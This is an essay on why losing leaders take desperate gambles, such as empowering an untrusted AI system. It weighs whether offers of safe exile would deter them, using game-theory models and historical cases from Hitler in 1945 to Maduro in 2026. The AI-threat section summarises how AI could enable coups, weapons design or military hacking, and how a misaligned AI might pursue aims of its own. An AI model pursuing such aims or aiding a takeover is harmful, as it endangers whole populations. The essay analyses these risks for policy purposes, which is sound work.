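# Desperation that no personal safe exit can relieve, and what it means for reckless use of AI

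## What can a safe exit remove from a desperate leader's gamble?

In political science, gambling for resurrection means taking a long shot that is bad on average, because ordinary defeat would be almost as bad for the decision-maker as total defeat. The usual example is a ruler who is losing a war. If he makes peace, he will probably fall from power, and his successors may imprison or kill him. If he fights on, he has a small chance of turning the war around, and he faces roughly the same fate if he loses everything. So he fights on, and his soldiers and citizens suffer most of the harm.

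A safe exit, or exit guarantee, is an old remedy that promises a leader safety through exile, amnesty or immunity if he gives up power. It makes defeat less dangerous for the person who decides whether to accept it. It might also help with a newer danger, that a ruler facing defeat will hand weapons or command to an AI system he has no good reason to trust, because he has no other way out. But it can only help where fear for his own safety drives the gamble. A leader may refuse to leave on principle, as Hitler refused to leave Berlin in 1945. He may belong to a regime whose members all expect punishment if it falls. Or he may be safe himself but believe that his country is about to lose its standing for good.

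### Why losing leaders take long shots

Heads of state usually know far more about a foreign conflict than the public does. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the public) depends on another (the leader) whose choices it cannot fully check. The public wants to deter leaders who would start foolish wars, but it cannot tell whether a leader's decision was sensible when he made it. It therefore has to judge him by how the conflict turns out, and it dismisses leaders who lose.

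That rule is crude, because it sometimes removes a leader who made the best available choice in a hard case. It discourages military adventures before a war begins, but has the opposite effect once a war is going badly. The leader will be dismissed whether he makes peace now or suffers a worse defeat next year. Only an unlikely victory would save his job, so he continues a war that a well-informed public would end.

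Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection*, a short teaching page, describes the limiting case, in which a leader will suffer the same consequences whether he stops or fails, and so has nothing to lose by going on. Any chance of a turnaround, however slight, would then be enough reason to continue. For most real leaders, failing would be worse than stopping, and the size of that difference affects whether the gamble is worth taking.

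The public's ignorance is not essential to the argument. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, built a model in which everybody knows how the war is going and leaders gamble all the same. Their leader cares only about staying in office. He needs the support of more than half of a selectorate, the group of people whose backing keeps a leader in power, and its members are more likely to support him the better the war ends. If *s* is the probability that any one member supports him and *n* is the number of members, his chance of survival is approximately

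Φ[√n (s − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Below the halfway point the curve gets steeper as the outcome improves, and above it the curve flattens out.

Suppose a leader faces a selectorate of 200, and *s* equals the share of the disputed prize that his side ends up with. A settlement that gives his side 0.4 leaves him about an 8% chance of keeping office. If he instead stakes everything on a coin toss between 0.3 and 0.5, the average is still 0.4, so his country gains nothing from the toss, but his own chance of survival rises to about 25%. If the settlement is worth 0.6, he has about a 92% chance of keeping office by settling and about a 75% chance by tossing a coin between 0.5 and 0.7, so he will settle. With the same temperament in both cases, he takes risks when he is below the threshold for keeping his job and avoids them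 when he is above it.

Goemans and Fey also distinguish two kinds of gamble. A commander can weaken one part of the front to concentrate troops on another, a trade-off he can roughly calculate. Or he can try something new, such as an unfamiliar weapon or strategy, whose results nobody can predict well. Their main historical case is of the second kind. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders, pessimistic about a long war and afraid that a peace without gains would bring revolution at home, decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war against them. British leaders knew about the submarine threat and could have tried to avert it by offering better peace terms, but they preferred to let Germany gamble.

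That last detail helps explain the appeal of exit guarantees. In the model, an opponent can prevent a gamble by offering a settlement that is better than gambling, but will refuse to offer one that means giving up too much. Letting one man live abroad in comfort is a much smaller concession than giving up territory or war aims, at least in material terms. So if his personal fate is the obstacle, his opponents have a deal they can offer.

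### What happens to leaders who lose office

A guarantee of safe exit can remove little danger if most fallen leaders simply retire. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) compiled data on all 2,130 leaders who held executive power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, and recorded the worst thing that happened to each within a year of leaving. He separated regular exits, such as retirement, term limits and lost elections, from irregular ones, in which someone broke the rules to remove the leader. Most irregular exits are coups, revolts or assassinations, and a smaller number are removals by foreign states.

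| Manner of losing office | Safe | Exile | Prison | Killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular (1,298 leaders) | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregular (473 leaders) | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

Goemans gives a simple reason for this enormous difference. People who seize power by force jail, exile or kill the leader they overthrew because they worry that he will gather supporters and return. Voters don't have that worry about a defeated prime minister.

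Defeat in war had no significant effect on a leader's risk of regular removal but sharply raised the risk of irregular removal. In the statistical model, an autocrat who came to power irregularly and stays at peace has about a 9% risk of irregular removal within his first year and 21% within five years. If he starts a war in that first year and loses it, the risks are about 24% and 43%.

Downs and Rocke's original theory assumes, in Goemans's reading, that dismissal is the worst that can happen to a leader, so one already due for dismissal risks nothing further by losing a war. Goemans argues that his findings refute this, because defeat brings removal that ends in prison or death. So a president who expects to lose the next election has a great deal to lose from a failed war, while a leader who already expects a coup has much less. Goemans concedes that a gamble for survival might still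 be worth it for such a leader, although losing a full-scale war makes even his position worse. The leaders to worry about are therefore those who fear how they will lose office more than the loss itself, and a safe exit is meant for them.

Goemans counts exile as a punishment, and it is the most common fate after an irregular exit. An exit guarantee promises a more secure and comfortable exile, so it can mainly remove the risk of prison or death, which befell about 40% of irregularly removed leaders. That figure is only a rough measure of the risk a guarantee could remove. It presumably includes leaders who were removed by assassination, whom no promise of asylum would have helped, and it omits those who were imprisoned or killed after the first year. A ruler with many enemies may also judge his own risk to be far above the average.

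### An untrusted AI as the long shot

An untrusted AI is an AI system whose aims or reliability its users cannot vouch for. Reckless AI empowerment means giving such a system weapons, authority or freedom of action to avoid losing to a rival state or a domestic opponent. This is the second sort of gamble that Goemans and Fey describe, the use of a new weapon whose results nobody can calculate well. Unusually for a weapon, the AI may also turn out to have aims of its own.

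Such a gamble tempts a leader only if it seems to improve his odds. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways AI could do this. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover. A head of state might rely on its strategic advice and place AI systems loyal only to him inside the armed forces. The paper is about seizing power at home, not surviving a war, but a cornered ruler could want the same help. However, the coup scenario depends on AI systems that do what their masters want, and a ruler using an untrusted AI does not know whether it will do what he wants.

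The leader may still want to use the AI system even if he doubts it will do as he asks. Suppose he thinks he has a 0.1 chance of winning without it and a 0.8 chance if it does as he asks. If he thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will, and expects to lose otherwise, his overall chance with the system is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, which is still better than 0.1.

Two works on AI and conflict differ on the source of the recklessness. *ai takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states fight, lists among the causes of war a leader who stands to gain from it without suffering its harms. In that case, the leader's interests differ from his country's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states as single decision-makers. It finds conditions under which two states race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, although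 both accept that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the rival's head start more than the catastrophe. No leader in that model is acting to protect himself, so it is hard to see who could be offered exile.

### Three losses inside one concession

The contrast suggests dividing what a leader loses by conceding into three parts. The first is personal, and includes his freedom, his life and his position. The second falls on the party, army, family or community that has ruled with him, and the third on the rest of the nation. An exit guarantee changes only the personal loss. His decision depends on how much each loss matters to him, which may be very different from how much harm people suffer. A ruler who cares nothing for his country, for example, gives no weight to its loss of a province.

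Suppose a leader loses nothing if his gamble succeeds, 100 if it fails, and 85 if he concedes. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such losses in a real leader. Conceding is a little less bad than failing, which fits Goemans's finding that defeat does make matters worse. If *p* is the chance of success, the average loss from gambling is (1 − *p*) × 100. When *p* is 0.1, that loss is 90, which is more than 85, so he concedes. If an untrusted AI raises *p* to 0.4, the average loss falls to 60, so he gambles. Gambling becomes the better choice for him once *p* rises above 0.15.

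While the AI is available, the leader will concede only if someone reduces his loss from conceding to below 60. Four leaders receive an offer of exile. Before the offer, each would lose a total of 85 by conceding, so all four would gamble without it.

| What drives the leader | Own / group / nation, before the offer | After the offer | New total | Gambles if the chance of success is above | Choice at 0.4 |
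| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear for himself | 70 / 10 / 5 | 10 / 10 / 5 | 25 | 0.75 | Concedes |
| Fear for his group | 20 / 60 / 5 | 10 / 60 / 5 | 75 | 0.25 | Gambles |
| Fear of national decline | 5 / 5 / 75 | 0 / 5 / 75 | 80 | 0.20 | Gambles |
| Refusal on principle | 70 / 10 / 5 | 70 / 10 / 5 | 85 | 0.15 | Gambles |

For the leader who fears for himself, exile reduces the loss from conceding by 60 points, to 25. He would then gamble only if his chance of success were better than three in four.

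A safe exit reduces the loss by 10 points for the leader who fears for his group. A more generous offer would hardly help him. Even if exile were so pleasant that his own loss fell to zero, he would still lose 65 by conceding, because he would be leaving his people to face the consequences without him. The leader who fears national decline had almost nothing at stake personally, so his loss falls only from 85 to 80. His case also differs from the one Downs and Rocke described, in which a leader continues a war that a well-informed public would stop. If the public here dreads decline as much as the leader does, it may want the gamble too, and replacing him with someone more representative would not prevent it.

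Before exile is offered, a leader who would refuse it on principle faces the same losses as one who fears for himself. He finds exile as bad as death, so the offer leaves the 70 unchanged. An outsider who knew only that both men expected to die after defeat could not tell which of them would accept. If we know only the danger that desperate leaders face, it is therefore hard to estimate what share of them would accept exile.

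The offer can also fail with the one leader it suits. To deter him, it has to lapse if he gambles. Suppose exile remained open after a failed gamble and reduced that loss by the same 60 points. He would then lose 40 points if the gamble failed, for an average loss of 24 from gambling, against 25 from conceding. He would gamble, though by a narrow margin. Even if the offer did lapse, exile on these terms would no longer deter him if he came to believe that the AI gave him a 0.8 chance of success, because his average loss from gambling would be only 20.

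This analysis makes two simplifications. The first is that the leader believes the guarantee. Real leaders have reason to doubt such promises, since a host government can change its mind or lose power. In the example, the first leader would accept the offer even with a fair amount of doubt. If a broken promise would leave him with his original loss of 70, he concedes as long as he thinks the chance that his hosts keep their word is above about 42%. Exit guarantees work best when leaders fully believe them, so under this assumption any gambling that remains in the example comes from something other than distrust of the promise.

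The second simplification is that the leader ignores any harm an AI might do to everyone else. He counts a failed gamble as a loss of 100 whether the AI only loses him the war or also does far wider damage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a related weakness in its own model of AI competition, which treats decisive defeat by a rival state as no better than nuclear war or loss of control to a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The paper calls this unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. A leader who felt that way would count failure as a much greater loss. In the worked example, once he counts it as more than about 142, he concedes even at a 0.4 chance of success and with no offer of exile.

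## Why do some leaders refuse a safe exit?

A leader refuses a safe exit on principle when he believes the offer is real but turns it down because leaving would betray a cause, an office or a people. It is hard to prove that any real leader has done this, because a historian needs evidence that somebody made an offer, that the leader believed it, and that he refused on principle and not because, say, he still expected to win. Hitler's case, the usual example, is weaker than it looks because nobody who could have guaranteed his safety ever offered to do so.

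### Hitler in Berlin, 20 to 30 April 1945

On 20 April 1945, Hitler's fifty-sixth birthday, Soviet artillery began shelling Berlin. Senior Nazis who came to congratulate him urged him to go south to Berchtesgaden, his mountain residence in Bavaria, while the roads were still open. He let many of them leave but put off his own decision. Gerhard Herrgesell, a stenographer at his military conferences, remembered that talks continued through most of the next day without settling whether the remaining staff would move south. His account is in *STORY OF LAST DAYS IN BERLIN*, available in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers.

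Hitler decided on 22 April to die in Berlin, according to the account Herrgesell gave a reporter for TIME's *Adolf Hitler's Last Hours*. At a briefing that lasted nearly five hours, Hitler said ten or twenty times that he wanted to die there. He had lost confidence in the army long before, and now he had lost it in the Waffen-SS, the elite troops he had always counted on. At a shorter meeting, with only three advisers and two stenographers present, he said that dying in Berlin was the greatest service he could do for the honour of the German nation.

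Hitler's advisers objected. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, told him sharply that he was contradicting his own plans, and Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, backed Keitel. They wanted him to go to southern Germany or Norway, according to *HITLER ADAMANT*, another press version of Herrgesell's story, on Papers Past. General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations, called Berlin a mousetrap and said he would not stay there. When Jodl added that German forces outside the city might still change the situation, Hitler shrugged and told his advisers to do whatever they wanted. He also said that Göring, his expected successor, would negotiate. Herrgesell told TIME that nobody knew whether this was an order or a prediction.

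On this evidence, Hitler had mostly stopped gambling by the time he refused to leave. Until then, according to *Hitlers last days in the Bunker 1945*, which draws on a US Army correspondent's talks with captured Nazi leaders, he was determined to fight on in the hope of a deadlock or a split among the Allies. Some of that hope may have returned in the last week. On 29 April he told his driver that everyone was waiting for General Wenck, whose army was supposed to relieve Berlin, though he may only have been pretending to be hopeful.

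People kept asking Hitler to leave until the last hour of his life. The US archivist Greg Bradsher collected their accounts, many from post-war interrogations and memoirs, in *Hunting Hitler Part II* and *Hunting Hitler Part IV*.

| When | Who urged him to go | Where or how | His answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 April | Keitel and Bormann | Southern Germany or Norway | He would die in Berlin |
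| 29 April, about 10 p.m. | Johann Rattenhuber, his security chief | Escape from Berlin | Everything was in ruins, and flight meant falling into Russian hands |
| 29 April, later that evening | General Helmuth Weidling, commandant of Berlin | Break out with the garrison | A flat refusal |
| 30 April, early afternoon | Hans Baur, his pilot | By air to Argentina, Japan, Japanese-held Manchukuo or friendly Arabs | He would stand or fall with Berlin |
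| 30 April, about 3.30 p.m. | Magda Goebbels | Berchtesgaden | Suicide was the only course left |
| Minutes later | Joseph Goebbels | Out of Berlin with the Hitler Youth | His decision had not changed |

He shot himself before four o'clock.

Of all these people, only Baur was proposing a refuge outside German control, since German troops still occupied Norway. Hitler replied that in Berchtesgaden, or with Admiral Karl Dönitz in Flensburg, he would be in the same situation again within two weeks, which was no reason to reject Argentina. But he also said that a person must have the courage to suffer the consequences of his actions. That remark is the closest he came to refusing a personal escape on principle, and it depends on Baur's memory. As a pilot, Baur could not offer asylum, and it is doubtful that any aircraft could have taken Hitler from a surrounded Berlin to such a refuge.

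### What kept him there

Hitler gave his reasons in *Adolf Hitler's Final Political Testament*, written at four in the morning on 29 April. He wrote that he could not forsake the capital, that he wanted to share the fate of the millions who had stayed, and that he preferred death to "cowardly abdication or even capitulation". He wanted German officers to consider it impossible to surrender a town, and predicted that his death and his soldiers' sacrifices would one day revive National Socialism. He expelled Göring and Himmler from the party for negotiating with the enemy behind his back, and named a new government under Dönitz to continue the war.

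Hitler wrote his testament for posterity, and much of it is antisemitic propaganda that blames Jews for the war he had started, so it is poor evidence of his private motives. But it does include a less heroic reason for choosing death, that he did not want his enemies to capture him and put him on show. In *Adolf Hitler: Last Will* (1945), the private will he made that same night, he wrote that he was choosing death to escape the disgrace of deposition or capitulation.

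Both documents refer to November 1918, when revolution brought down the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and a new government signed an armistice while German armies still stood on foreign soil. Hitler built his career on the claim that traitors at home had stabbed an undefeated army in the back, and on the day he invaded Poland he promised the Reichstag that there would never be another November 1918. In Rees and Kershaw's interview *Hitler in April 1945*, the historian Ian Kershaw says Hitler held this position to the end. It was a reason not to surrender, but he could have escaped without surrendering. However, the Kaiser had fled, and the phrase "cowardly abdication" is probably aimed at him.

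The witnesses repeatedly describe Hitler's fear of capture. He told his guards to burn his body so that the Russians could not exhibit it in Moscow. Late on 29 April he heard that Italian partisans had executed Mussolini, and that night he told his secretaries that he knew from Mussolini's example how his enemies would treat him. He must have made his decision before the news came, since he had signed the testament some eighteen hours earlier. Rattenhuber, who had heard him talk that evening about a mission from heaven, thought Hitler had lost his head from fear.

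Fear of capture adequately explains why Hitler chose suicide over surrender, and by 29 April it was also a good reason not to try to slip through the Russian lines. It is a weaker explanation for why he stayed in Berlin on 22 April, when he could probably still have gone south, because a man who mainly dreaded capture would have left. Ideology and his idea of his own place in history seem to explain that decision better, perhaps together with exhaustion, since Kershaw describes him as a physical and mental wreck by then.

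### An offer that nobody made

The Allies had demanded Germany's unconditional surrender since January 1943. They had also promised to pursue war criminals wherever they went and warned neutral governments not to shelter Axis leaders. Hitler therefore had no safe exit available when he refused to flee. Everything in his career suggests that he would have turned down a credible offer of refuge in a neutral country in the summer of 1944, but that is a judgement of his character, and nobody can know because no one made him such an offer.

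Kaiser Wilhelm II had somewhere to go. On 9 November 1918 he was at army headquarters in Spa, Belgium, talking of leading his troops home to put down the revolution. General Wilhelm Groener told him that the army would march home under its own commanders but not under him. The chancellor, in Berlin, announced the Kaiser's abdication without waiting for his consent. Some of the people around Wilhelm thought he should seek death at the front, but the next morning he crossed into the Netherlands. The Treaty of Versailles called for his trial, but the Dutch refused to hand him over, and he lived there until he died in 1941.

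A ruler with a very high view of his office, who had just been talking of marching on Berlin, left within a day once his army had abandoned him and a neutral border was close. We should therefore be careful about reading principle into what a leader says while he has no way out. But we can't infer from this how Hitler would have acted, because the two men had different temperaments and Hitler had vastly more to answer for.

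### The demolition order

On 19 March 1945, six weeks before his death, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in Germany that the enemy might use, including factories, bridges, railways, communications and supply installations. The order is often called the Nero Decree. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, toured the country persuading generals, industrialists and regional party leaders not to carry it out. At the end of March Speer got Hitler to put his ministry in charge of the demolitions, and used that authority to prevent most of them.

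Speer later reported that Hitler told him at the time that if the war was lost, the nation would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve what Germans would require for even a primitive existence. We have only Speer's word for this, and he spent decades improving his own reputation. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Candor and Lies of Nazi Officer Albert Speer*, he claimed to have planned to kill Hitler by dropping poison gas into the bunker's air intake, and the other defendants at Nuremberg laughed when they heard it. But the order itself is not in doubt, and factory managers and local officials had their own reasons to ignore it.

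In Harvard Law School's transcript of the Nuremberg trial, Speer tells a similar story. He testified that in February 1945 Goebbels urged Hitler to withdraw from the Geneva Convention and fight without regard for any international agreement. Hitler had already approved the idea, Speer said, but it failed because military leaders resisted it. Speer had heard this second-hand from Goebbels's state secretary.

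These episodes suggest that some rulers may not reason like the leader in the earlier worked example, who concedes if he thinks a runaway AI would be much worse than his own defeat. A ruler who would destroy his own country's bridges and factories after losing a war does not seem to care much what happens to the survivors. The harm an untrusted AI might do after his death would hardly deter him from using it. In March 1945 the damage was limited because Hitler needed other people to carry out his orders, and many of them wouldn't. If machines could have done the work, Speer could not have limited the damage by persuading people to disobey.

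The last months of the war were among its deadliest for Germans. The military historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated that about 1.2 million German servicemen died in the final battles between January and May 1945, or nearly 300,000 a month. Civilian deaths came on top of that. Most of these men died before 22 April, so the cause was Hitler's refusal to end a lost war rather than his refusal to leave Berlin in the last week. Kershaw observes that moves towards capitulation began as soon as Hitler was dead, despite his instructions, and the final surrender took effect on 8 May. An earlier departure would therefore probably have saved a great many lives.

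### Maduro and the bluff he thought he saw

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face drug charges. He had passed up several chances to leave. *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (Parraga, Spetalnick and Kinosian, Reuters, 2025) describes a call with President Trump on 21 November. Maduro said he would go if he and his family received a full amnesty, including an end to US sanctions and to a case before the International Criminal Court (ICC). He also asked for sanctions relief for more than 100 officials. Trump rejected most of this and gave him a week to leave with his family for any country he liked, but Maduro did not leave within the week.

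More offers reportedly followed. NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, describes a Russian proposal that would have let him keep his money, with Vladimir Putin guaranteeing his security. TheWrap's *Maduro's 'Regular Public Dancing' Was a Factor in Trump's Decision to Strike* reports that US and Venezuelan officials told The New York Times he rejected an ultimatum in late December to step down and accept exile in Turkey. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, denied that his government had received any such proposal (Turkish Minute, 2026). In an interview quoted in Sharma's *'He could have left Venezuela'* (2026), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Maduro could have left as late as a week and a half before the raid.

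Maduro seems to have thought he could get better terms for leaving by waiting. He publicly swore absolute loyalty to the Venezuelan people on 1 December, but ten days earlier he had stated his terms for leaving, which a leader who refuses on principle would not do. In The New York Times' *The Fall of a Strongman*, people close to him said he kept insisting the Americans would not dare attack Caracas. They said that in late December he still believed he had time to negotiate, either to stay in power or to leave when it suited him. He spent New Year's Eve at home and seemed relaxed, according to The Star's *The mistake that cost Maduro everything* (2026).

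Most accounts of generous offers come from officials of the government that seized Maduro, who had an interest in making him look unreasonable. *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (The New York Times, 2026) also reported that Trump said he had vetoed a deal to head off the raid after Maduro offered access to Venezuelan oil. And Maduro may have doubted that he would be safe abroad, since Trump could not end an ICC case. Overconfidence still fits the record best. A more luxurious exile probably would not have persuaded him to leave, but convincing proof that the attack was coming might have. He would also have been wise not to count on his own government, which by October 2026 had confirmed that it never sought his release or claimed immunity for him (Primera, 2026, *Venezuela confirms it did not seek Nicolás Maduro's release or request immunity*).

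### Gaddafi and the guarantee he could not trust

Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had good reason to think that no refuge was safe. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, had accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court was still trying him when Libya's civil war broke out in 2011. The UN Security Council referred Libya to the International Criminal Court that February, and in June the ICC issued a warrant for Gaddafi's arrest. Any country that belonged to it then had a legal duty to arrest him. He stayed in Libya, and rebels captured and killed him in October.

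In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric uses Gaddafi as an example of a modern ruler for whom exile had lost its appeal. The evidence is circumstantial, because Gaddafi could have had good reason to distrust an offer of exile and still have refused it for another reason. Early in the uprising, he had also vowed on television to die a martyr in Libya. He may have said this because he refused exile on principle, because he expected to win, or because he had nowhere to go and wanted to keep his soldiers loyal.

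### Zelensky and a nation that wanted to fight

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States offered to help President Volodymyr Zelensky leave Kyiv. The Associated Press, citing a US intelligence official, reported that he asked for ammunition instead of a ride. Nobody has been able to confirm his exact words, but he stayed, and on 25 February he filmed himself in the street with his closest colleagues to prove it.

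His refusal comes very close to one on principle, since leaving would plainly have meant deserting his office and his people. But the Americans were offering to evacuate him, not asking him to give up power, and he could have gone on leading Ukraine from abroad. The public was also on his side. The Ukrainian polling firm Rating Group found at the end of that month that about nine in ten respondents supported him, so there is little sign of the gap between leader and public that Downs and Rocke described. Six months earlier, Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, had fled Kabul, and the Taliban were in his palace the same day. A leader who refuses to leave for Zelensky's reasons may still be tempted by a dangerous weapon, but he would be using it for a cause most of his people share, and a safe home abroad for him would not make them feel safer.

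### Sinwar in Gaza

Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, may be a better example than Hitler of a leader who refused a safe exit. After Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Arab mediators had offered him a way out of Gaza early in the war if he let Egypt negotiate for Hamas over the hostages. According to the newspaper, he replied that he was not under siege but on Palestinian land. In September 2024 an Israeli official had also publicly suggested safe passage for him and his family if Hamas released the hostages and gave up control of Gaza.

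Sinwar did have an offer, and his reported reply is a statement of principle from a man in extreme danger. It is much less clear whether he believed the offer. Israel's leaders had promised to hunt down the heads of Hamas wherever they were, and in July 2024 Israel killed the group's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in Tehran. Sinwar's messages to colleagues, which the same newspaper had published that June, suggest that he also thought the war was going his way politically. If so, all three of the other explanations could apply to him, including a sense of duty to a people under attack, and principle is at best the most likely of several motives. Historians usually have to infer a leader's motives from what he told people he wanted to impress, and he may not have been sure of them himself.

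### What happens when somebody puts a price on a sacred value

An experiment, unlike a historical case, can vary the offer while keeping everything else the same. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports such an experiment with 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issue the researchers put to them. Some treated the issue as a sacred value, meaning they rejected any trade over it for peace, however much their people would gain. Land was a sacred value for 46% of the settlers, and the right to return to their former homes in Israel was one for about 80% of the refugees. Among the students, 54% treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred values.

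The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first asked for a painful concession. In one experiment, settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added a material reward, which for the settlers was a payment to Israel from the United States of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third had no reward, but the other side also gave up something sacred. In the settlers' version, the Palestinians would abandon their right of return. In a student experiment about East Jerusalem, the reward was $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years, and Israel's symbolic concession was a formal declaration giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

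The reward reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who opposed the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred, and increased both among those who did hold it sacred. This reversal appeared in all three groups. For settlers and students, differences that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on these people. It cut by about half the odds that students would feel intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among the settlers fell to about a quarter of its former level. The participants did not think the concession made the deal any more likely to work, so they apparently valued it as a gesture.

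An exit guarantee resembles the version with the reward, since it offers comfort and money in return for giving something up. If a ruler regards his office or his cause as sacred, a richer offer could be worse than none. Suppose the leader in the earlier example who refuses on principle takes the offer as an insult. Conceding now feels like taking a bribe, so he counts it as a loss of 90 instead of 85. He would then gamble at any chance of success above 0.10, rather than above 0.15, so a policy meant to prevent gambles would make him more willing to gamble.

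It is uncertain how far this applies to rulers, but interviews with leaders offer some evidence. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the same conflict to compare their answers with those of their publics. In a 2006 interview quoted by Ginges and colleagues, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. But Ramadan Shallah, the head of Islamic Jihad, told Atran and Axelrod in a 2009 interview, quoted in the later review *What Sustains Wars*, that he would never accept the existence of Israel. Interviews are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, and leaders may posture for an interviewer as easily as for a crowd.

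The experiments also differ from an offer of exile in several ways. Participants could express indignation without risk, whereas a ruler who turns down exile may die for it. The rewards went to a whole people, while exile benefits one man and his family. Each experiment tested only one size of reward, so a larger sum might have worked. Earlier laboratory studies had led other psychologists to suspect this and to call such values "pseudosacred". Rulers are also unusual in that most of them rose to power by making deals.

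The effect may also reach rulers who do not hold the value sacred themselves. A leader whose followers do hold it sacred would look like a traitor to them if he took a villa and a pension. He might refuse because he fears their anger, and outsiders could not tell whether he acted from fear or conviction. In a later review, Ginges and Atran argue that people sometimes act on principle rather than expected outcomes when the two conflict, and that usually only a small part of a population commits violence for such reasons. If rulers are similar, most would take a good offer and a few would find it disgusting.

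### How many rulers go into exile

Goemans's percentages imply that about 260 of the rulers in his data went into exile, roughly 190 of them after an irregular exit. Many exiled rulers had ruled harshly. Krcmaric mentions Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who went to Hawaii; Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, who went to the French Riviera; and Idi Amin of Uganda, who settled in Saudi Arabia.

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) compares rulers who had presided over mass atrocities with rulers who had not. In the past, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since 1998, when governments agreed to create the ICC and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet, rulers responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go. Other things also changed in those decades, so the courts may not explain the whole difference. But it is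 hard to see why refusal on principle would have become so much more common among the worst rulers in particular. Many of those who now stay would probably leave if they thought they would be safe. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that refusal on principle is widespread.

We still can't tell from these two studies how many rulers refuse on principle, because they record where leaders ended up but not the offers they received or the reasons they gave. A ruler who refused every offer and stayed in power does not appear among the fallen. One who refused and then fell is probably among the roughly 190 irregularly removed leaders whom Goemans lists as imprisoned or killed. But that figure includes men who died in surprise coups or never had an offer, so it is only a very loose upper limit. The famous candidates, such as Hitler or Francisco Solano López of Paraguay, who died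 fighting in 1870, may be famous because they were unusual.

Leaders who refuse exile can also change their minds. Bashar al-Assad of Syria flew to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels closed in on Damascus. Krcmaric had earlier used him as one of his examples of a ruler who clung to power because exile was no longer safe, and after years of civil war an observer might well have concluded that he would never leave.

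## What happens when a regime's members share one fate?

Exile has kept Bashar al-Assad alive and comfortable. *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile* (Perry, 2026) reports that he moves under guard between a penthouse and a villa, reads ophthalmology books and plays computer games, while Syria's new rulers put his regime on trial in absentia. Most of the people who fought for him had to stay in Syria. A regime has a shared fate when its members or supporters expect to suffer together if it falls, whatever happens to the leader, so exile for the leader alone does not change what they expect.

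People can come to share a fate in at least three ways. They may belong to the ruler's ethnic or religious group, and enemies may blame the whole group for what he did, including people who never held office. They may share guilt because they committed crimes for the regime, or knew about them and kept quiet. Or they may work for an institution, such as a political army with its own businesses, that would lose its power and wealth under any other government.

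Most such regimes have more than one of these ties, and some are easier for an individual to escape than others. An official can look for another job, and a war criminal can sometimes trade testimony for leniency. But an Alawite, a member of Assad's religious minority, can't shed that identity when gunmen are targeting people for it.

### What the leader leaves behind

In the earlier worked example, a leader who fears for himself accepts exile rather than use an untrusted AI that gives him a 0.4 chance of success. Suppose he has a deputy who would lose 80 if the regime gave in, because its enemies would imprison him and take revenge on his relatives. Like the leader, the deputy loses 100 if a gamble fails and nothing if it succeeds, so he will gamble whenever the chance of success is above 0.20.

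If the leader orders his forces to stand down before he leaves, and they obey, the war ends. But if he leaves without giving that order, the deputy inherits the same war and the same AI system. The deputy loses 60 on average by gambling and 80 by conceding, so he gambles, and the guarantee has only changed who makes the decision.

The leader's departure could make the deputy more willing to gamble. Courts and victims who can't reach the leader may focus on whoever is left. If that raises the deputy's loss from conceding to 90, he will gamble at any chance of success above 0.10. Members with money abroad will probably leave too, so those who stay may be the ones with the fewest alternatives. The leader may also have been the only person who could have ordered a surrender and had everyone obey.

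On the other hand, an absent leader is easy to blame. If the deputy can persuade people that he was only following orders, his loss from conceding might fall to 55, and then he would give up too. Soldiers may also see little point in fighting for a man who has run away, which would make any gamble less likely to succeed.

### Himmler at Posen

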